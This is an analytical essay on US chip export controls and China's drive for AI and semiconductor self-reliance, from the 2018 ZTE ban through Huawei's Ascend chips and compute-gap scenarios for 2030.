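In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) mentions ZTE in a lecture on artificial intelligence that recommends China build an "independent and controllable" AI system, from chips to software. He said American companies such as Google and IBM already led in AI chips, servers and operating systems, while no Chinese firm ranked among the top ten makers of AI chips. China's established formula for its technology priorities covered core components, high-end chips and foundational software.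 Tan proposed a new version for AI that included machine learning methods, low-energy computing chips and platforms for developing AI. He argued that China could depend on foreign suppliers for AI just as ZTE had for telecom equipment, and should act before anyone tested that dependence.

Xi made a similar demand that same autumn. On 31 October 2018 he chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. He said China must ensure that core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands", according to the official summary in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). The Politburo's next study session on AI was on 25 April 2025. Xi urged the country to concentrate on "high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to the summary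 translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Neither summary mentions ZTE.

Specialists disagree about why Xi used this language in 2025. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called it a direct response to American policies, including a planned rule on where advanced AI could be developed and deployed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely it matched the Party's earlier messages on AI. They can both be right. The wish to control core technology goes back at least to 2018, but by 2025 American restrictions applied to AI chips, so Xi had a much more immediate reason to repeat it than the memory of ZTE.

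Current policy also supports this reading. On 12 March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that its drafters call for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology and for "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and foundational software. They also want China to "explore development paths" for general artificial intelligence. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo noted in the same forum that the drafters treat chips as one part of a linked system with AI models, cloud computing and applications.

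Triolo considers the new plan more driven by security than the 2021 plan, which officials drafted before the American controls of 2022. In Triolo's reading, the 2021 plan treated chips and AI mainly as matters of modernisation and industrial upgrading, even though it came after the ZTE and Huawei cases. This makes it harder to trace China's AI policy straight back to ZTE. Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) offers a partial compromise, dating the intensified push for self-reliance to the American clampdown "since 2018" as a whole.

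Some of the worries have lasted, though. In February 2026 leaders of China's chip industry published an article in *Science and Technology Review*, the journal that had carried Li Guojie's editorial. The research firm TrendForce reports that they named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, especially lithography machines, as the areas where the United States was containing China. *Science and Technology Daily* had already written about the software and the lithography machines in spring 2018.

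### Turning point or acceleration

The main objection to the wake-up story is that China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology long before April 2018. Self-reliance was a slogan under Mao. The term "core technologies" became prominent in a 2006 national science plan, according to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024). In 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry and the government launched the Big Fund. A 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 aimed to have "basically achieved" the replacement of imports in key industries by 2025. *American Affairs* describes these policies as a turning point in their own right.

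The official language also predated the ban. A 2016 national innovation strategy included the complaint that "key and core technologies are controlled by others", and Murphy notes that Xi often uses the same words. Xi gave a speech on core technology in April 2018, days after the order. According to *The Fab visualizations*, a website about the chip industry, he was refining a formulation he had used since 2016, and the text of the speech did not mention ZTE.

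Allen accepts most of this history but argues that the ZTE ban changed the reason for the policy. Before April 2018, he says, chip independence was one of many "nice to have" economic goals, and afterwards it was an urgent matter of national security.

This is persuasive, but security fears were not new either. Dallas found an earlier lasting jump in newspaper coverage of information security after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Those fears were mostly about spying through American equipment, while the ZTE ban raised the fear of losing the equipment altogether. The 2015 ban on sales to Chinese supercomputing centres had affected only a few research sites.

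The ban could also have given reluctant companies a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as Beijing had been asking them to do. Suppose an American chip saves a manufacturer $10 million a year compared with the best Chinese one, but suddenly losing it would cost $1 billion. The American chip is the better buy as long as the chance of a cut-off in any year is below 1 per cent ($10 million divided by $1 billion). Few managers would have put the risk that high before April 2018, but many might have after watching ZTE shut down.

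The evidence that the ZTE ban led companies to switch to Chinese chips is weaker than the reasons for expecting it to. Stockpiling shows that companies took the risk seriously, but in the short run it meant buying more American chips. Even ZTE was still buying them in late 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* links a rise in purchases of Chinese chips to the controls of 2022 and 2023. In 2018, Li Guojie doubted that fear would be enough. He wanted government departments and state-owned organisations to provide a protected market where Chinese chips could improve through use. He also warned against panic, since China could not replace every imported chip and did not need to.

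Allen concedes that ZTE was not the only cause. He also lists the American sanctions on Huawei and Fujian Jinhua, the Dutch government's decision to block exports of the most advanced lithography machines, and the trade war. These other events make it hard to tie the later evidence to ZTE. By the end of 2019, when the Big Fund had its new money, BIS had put both Huawei and Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. Document No. 8 came two months after the American rule that cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. Dallas quotes an article in which a Chinese economic newspaper renounced the old view that it is "better to buy than to build", but the article appeared in May 2019, the week after the Huawei listing.

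The evidence from the spring to the autumn of 2018 is cleaner, although the trade dispute was already under way. The jump in press coverage, the 35 articles, Li Guojie's editorial, Tan's lecture and the start of Huawei's stockpile together make a good case that the ZTE ban changed the debate and frightened at least one very large company. On the spending and laws that followed, the USCC's *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022), from the commission that heard Dallas's testimony, is more cautious, saying that American actions against Chinese telecom companies, together with the sanctions on Russia, led Beijing "to hasten longstanding plans". If BIS had only fined ZTE in April 2018, the Huawei listing would probably have set off much the same response about a year later.

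## Whether using the leverage has weakened it

A supplier that cuts off a customer gives that customer a reason to find or build a replacement. If the replacement works, the supplier cannot do the same harm again. People who cite the ZTE ban as proof of American power and people who call it China's wake-up call mostly agree about what happened in 2018, but they disagree about how much of that power Washington has since used up.

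### The argument that leverage wears out

In mid-2026 Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, thanked the United States for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow". The translation comes from TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* (2026), which credits a post on the Chinese platform Weixin. *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Xu was answering a question about how Huawei had developed a new chip design.

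Xu gave his reasons more fully at a press session in Shanghai in September. 母 (2026), in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* ("Huawei Pioneers a Computing Architecture for the AI Era"), quotes him as saying that China cannot depend on someone who sells it a chip today and refuses tomorrow. He thinks a somewhat worse Chinese chip is better than constant worry. In November Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also thanked President Trump in an interview with the New York Times, as Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*.

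Both men have an interest in this story. Huawei sells chips in the market that American rules partly cleared of competitors, and it has reason to tell customers that sanctions aren't working. Still, the mechanism makes sense. American controls went some way towards creating the protected market that Li Guojie had wanted for Chinese chips. The Peking University professor Lu Feng argued in 2023, in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, that the controls would make it easier to persuade Chinese chip companies to buy from each other. A manufacturer that would have chosen the better American part can no longer buy it, and its orders help pay for the next version of the Chinese one.

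Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, opposes tighter controls for this reason. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, he and his allies argue that such controls would only speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Nvidia would also sell more chips without tighter controls.

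### Why later controls may have cost little

Gregory Allen accepts that such a trade-off exists. In his report for CSIS, he compares it with Russia's use of natural gas against Europe, which drove European governments to look for energy elsewhere. But he argues that the trade-off mattered much less by the time President Biden took office in 2021, because China's leaders had already decided to build an all-Chinese supply chain as fast as they could. A senior American official told CSIS that China's effort was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before October 2022. In Allen's view, Washington could no longer persuade Beijing to give up on self-reliance, so it tried to make the policy fail.

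In the earlier example of a manufacturer choosing between chips, switching was worthwhile once the yearly risk of a cut-off passed 1 per cent. A ban that raises the manager's estimate of that risk from 0.5 to 5 per cent is therefore a reason to switch. If a later ban raises the estimate from 20 to 30 per cent, it doesn't affect the decision, because the manager should have switched already.

Allen's argument is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. ZTE was still buying American chips in late 2025, and AI developers have gone to great lengths to get Nvidia's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Since Chinese companies still want American chips, new controls could push some of them towards Chinese ones,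 even if Beijing needed no more persuading.

Willingness to switch also helps little without an alternative. The October 2022 controls bring Chinese chipmakers customers by restricting AI chips, but limit how many chips they can make by restricting chipmaking tools. Allen wrote in 2023 that the rules had set back several leading Chinese firms by years, including the chip manufacturer SMIC and the lithography company SMEE. Xu's thanks for the growth in demand and effort do not account for the harm done by the tool restrictions.

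### What economists found

The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from a less famous BIS rule, which in 2007 restricted sales to China of certain goods with military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. For example, if patents rose by 50 per cent among exposed firms and 10 per cent among the others, the method would attribute 40 percentage points to the rule.

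Exposed firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their imports from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. These firms raised research and development (R&D) spending by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the comparison group, while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed 361 per cent more patents in related technologies, but from such a low base that the increase was only about 0.07 patents per firm each year.

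The two groups' patenting had followed similar paths before 2007, which supports the comparison. However, BIS chose which products to drop mainly according to their military use, and China's 2006 science plan had just begun promoting "core technologies", so firms that bought the more sensitive products might have increased their research anyway. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and past research, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

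*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), offers evidence to the contrary. It compared Chinese firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Listed firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents, or 14.0 per cent fewer when adjusted for quality, as measured by citations in later patents. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This suggests that the listing hurt innovation more by breaking up research partnerships than by withholding parts. The decline was smaller among firms with the largest stocks of patents.

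Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, looked at company accounts instead of patents. They work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. Of 1,227 Chinese entities on the list, 149 had enough data. Listing cut their revenue by 58 per cent on average, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent, compared with similar unlisted firms. It had no clear effect on their solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can meet its debts. But the sample included only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any that collapsed quickly, so the evidence that listed firms survive is weaker than the evidence that they shrink.

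These results conflict less than they seem to. A company can lose half its revenue and still file more patents, because it needs new products to replace the old ones. The effect also depends on who loses access. The 2007 rule restricted products for buyers across China, so Chinese suppliers gained a group of customers who needed replacements. An Entity List entry restricts one company, and its unlisted rivals can keep buying American products. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that beyond the listed firms, patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields and fell in fields that use their technology.

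Some of the disagreement remains. Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers that find more innovation after Entity List entries, which contradicts the World Bank result on much the same question. Patent counts are also a poor guide to whether a Chinese part can replace an American one, since a firm can patent an idea long before it has a product anyone wants to buy.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of the ZTE ban. The data on the 2007 rule end in 2013, before the ban. ZTE could count as a listed firm in the other two studies because of its 2016 Entity List entry, but neither examines denial orders. ZTE was also far larger than the typical company in the accounts study. Its 2017 revenue was more than 150 times the study's average revenue before listing, which was about 700 million yuan.

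The 2007 study's design is probably more relevant to the AI controls, because the October 2022 rules also restrict products for a whole country. But the products restricted in 2022 are much harder to replace, and an increase in patents within six years is weak evidence of how long it takes to build an advanced lithography machine.

### Huawei and Chinese chips in late 2026

Huawei has been under American restrictions longer than any other large Chinese chip designer. After BIS listed it in 2019 and cut it off from foreign chip factories in 2020, its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion by 2024. Xu says Huawei's engineers redesigned hundreds of chips so that Chinese factories could make them. The company also had advantages that most listed firms lack. It already had a strong chip-design arm, and RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’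 and the Limits of US Sanctions* describes its collaboration with SMIC and the government support it received.

At the September session Xu said that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, judging by the figures Huawei could count. He gave no percentage and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Sales figures would miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese developers rent in foreign data centres. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026), which summarises a Fox News story, puts Huawei's expected chip revenue at about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

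The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, Stan reports. Huawei can still lead in China because the American and Chinese governments have both limited Nvidia's sales there, so China could be severely short of AI chips even if Huawei has a large share of the market.

Xu more or less confirmed the shortage, saying that Huawei was selling everything it could make, that the supply of Ascend chips still fell far short of Chinese demand, and that he wanted the supply chain to expand faster. Systems using the 950DT, the Ascend chip meant mainly for training AI models, were still in testing, and he expected to supply them in volume from the end of 2026 or early 2027. If he is right that production is now the limit, the restrictions on chipmaking tools matter more than any further ban on chips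 would.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 systems use a single high-speed link within and between cabinets, and Xu said that a cluster of 256,000 chips was being installed and tested. This helps, but it takes more chips to do the same work, which is a drawback when chips are scarce. Huawei has also promoted a "Tau scaling law", which aims to improve chips by moving signals through them faster instead of shrinking their parts. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, wrote in *The Chip Insider®–Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026) that there was "little new here".

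Chinese toolmakers have made some progress. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in autumn 2025, visitors crowded the stand of SiCarrier, a government-backed maker of machines that deposit very thin layers of material on chips, according to Michigan Public's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip* (2025). Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecom industry association, told China Daily in July 2025 that China had a "near-complete supply chain", but that lithography machines and specialty chemicals still needed upgrading.

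Of the 35 chokepoints of 2018, lithography and design software clearly remain. China has made more progress on AI chips, since Chinese buyers now use a domestic product in large numbers. Counting the technologies "solved" would be misleading, because China can learn to make something without its manufacturers choosing to buy it, as happened with ballpoint pen tips.

The shortage appears to affect AI models as well. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and named export controls as one of several causes.

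### Looser or tighter controls

China can withhold supplies too. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. That month Washington also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit earlier American limits. Washington reversed the decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over magnets. In October Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi, while Washington suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. Washington had designed the AI chip controls to hold China back, but it was now bargaining with them.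 China's leverage may weaken with use in the same way as America's. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that when China cut its rare-earth export quotas in 2010, companies elsewhere developed new supplies and technologies.

The Commerce Department tightened American policy again in November 2026 with an interim rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips could end up in China. According to Rhodium, the rule also stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

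Rhodium has estimated the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms under looser and tighter controls. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. In the tighter one, it stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
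|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls make the 2030 gap 3.4 times as large as it would be under looser ones (17 divided by 5) if Chinese output grows slowly, but only about 1.7 times as large if it grows quickly. American leverage thus shrinks as Chinese production improves, as the backfire argument predicts, but a good deal of it remains in 2030.

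The estimates also allow a rough test of the worst case for tighter controls, in which they cause Chinese output to grow quickly when it would have grown slowly under looser ones. In that case, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, but tighter controls still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. On these numbers, critics of tighter controls need to show that the harm comes after 2030, or that lost sales and Chinese retaliation outweigh a temporary lead.

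The value of a temporary lead depends on what AI can do by the time China catches up. Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI systems can soon build their successors without human help, a large advantage in 2027 could be decisive even if China later caught up in chips. If the effects arrive gradually, the state of Chinese industry in the 2030s matters more. Wessner (2026) focuses on the longer term in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concluding that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

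Rhodium expects Washington to follow neither path consistently, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. Beijing would then still pursue self-reliance, and the United States would get less than the full benefit of tighter controls. Even the tighter path assumes enforcement that Washington has not managed so far, as the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China suggest.
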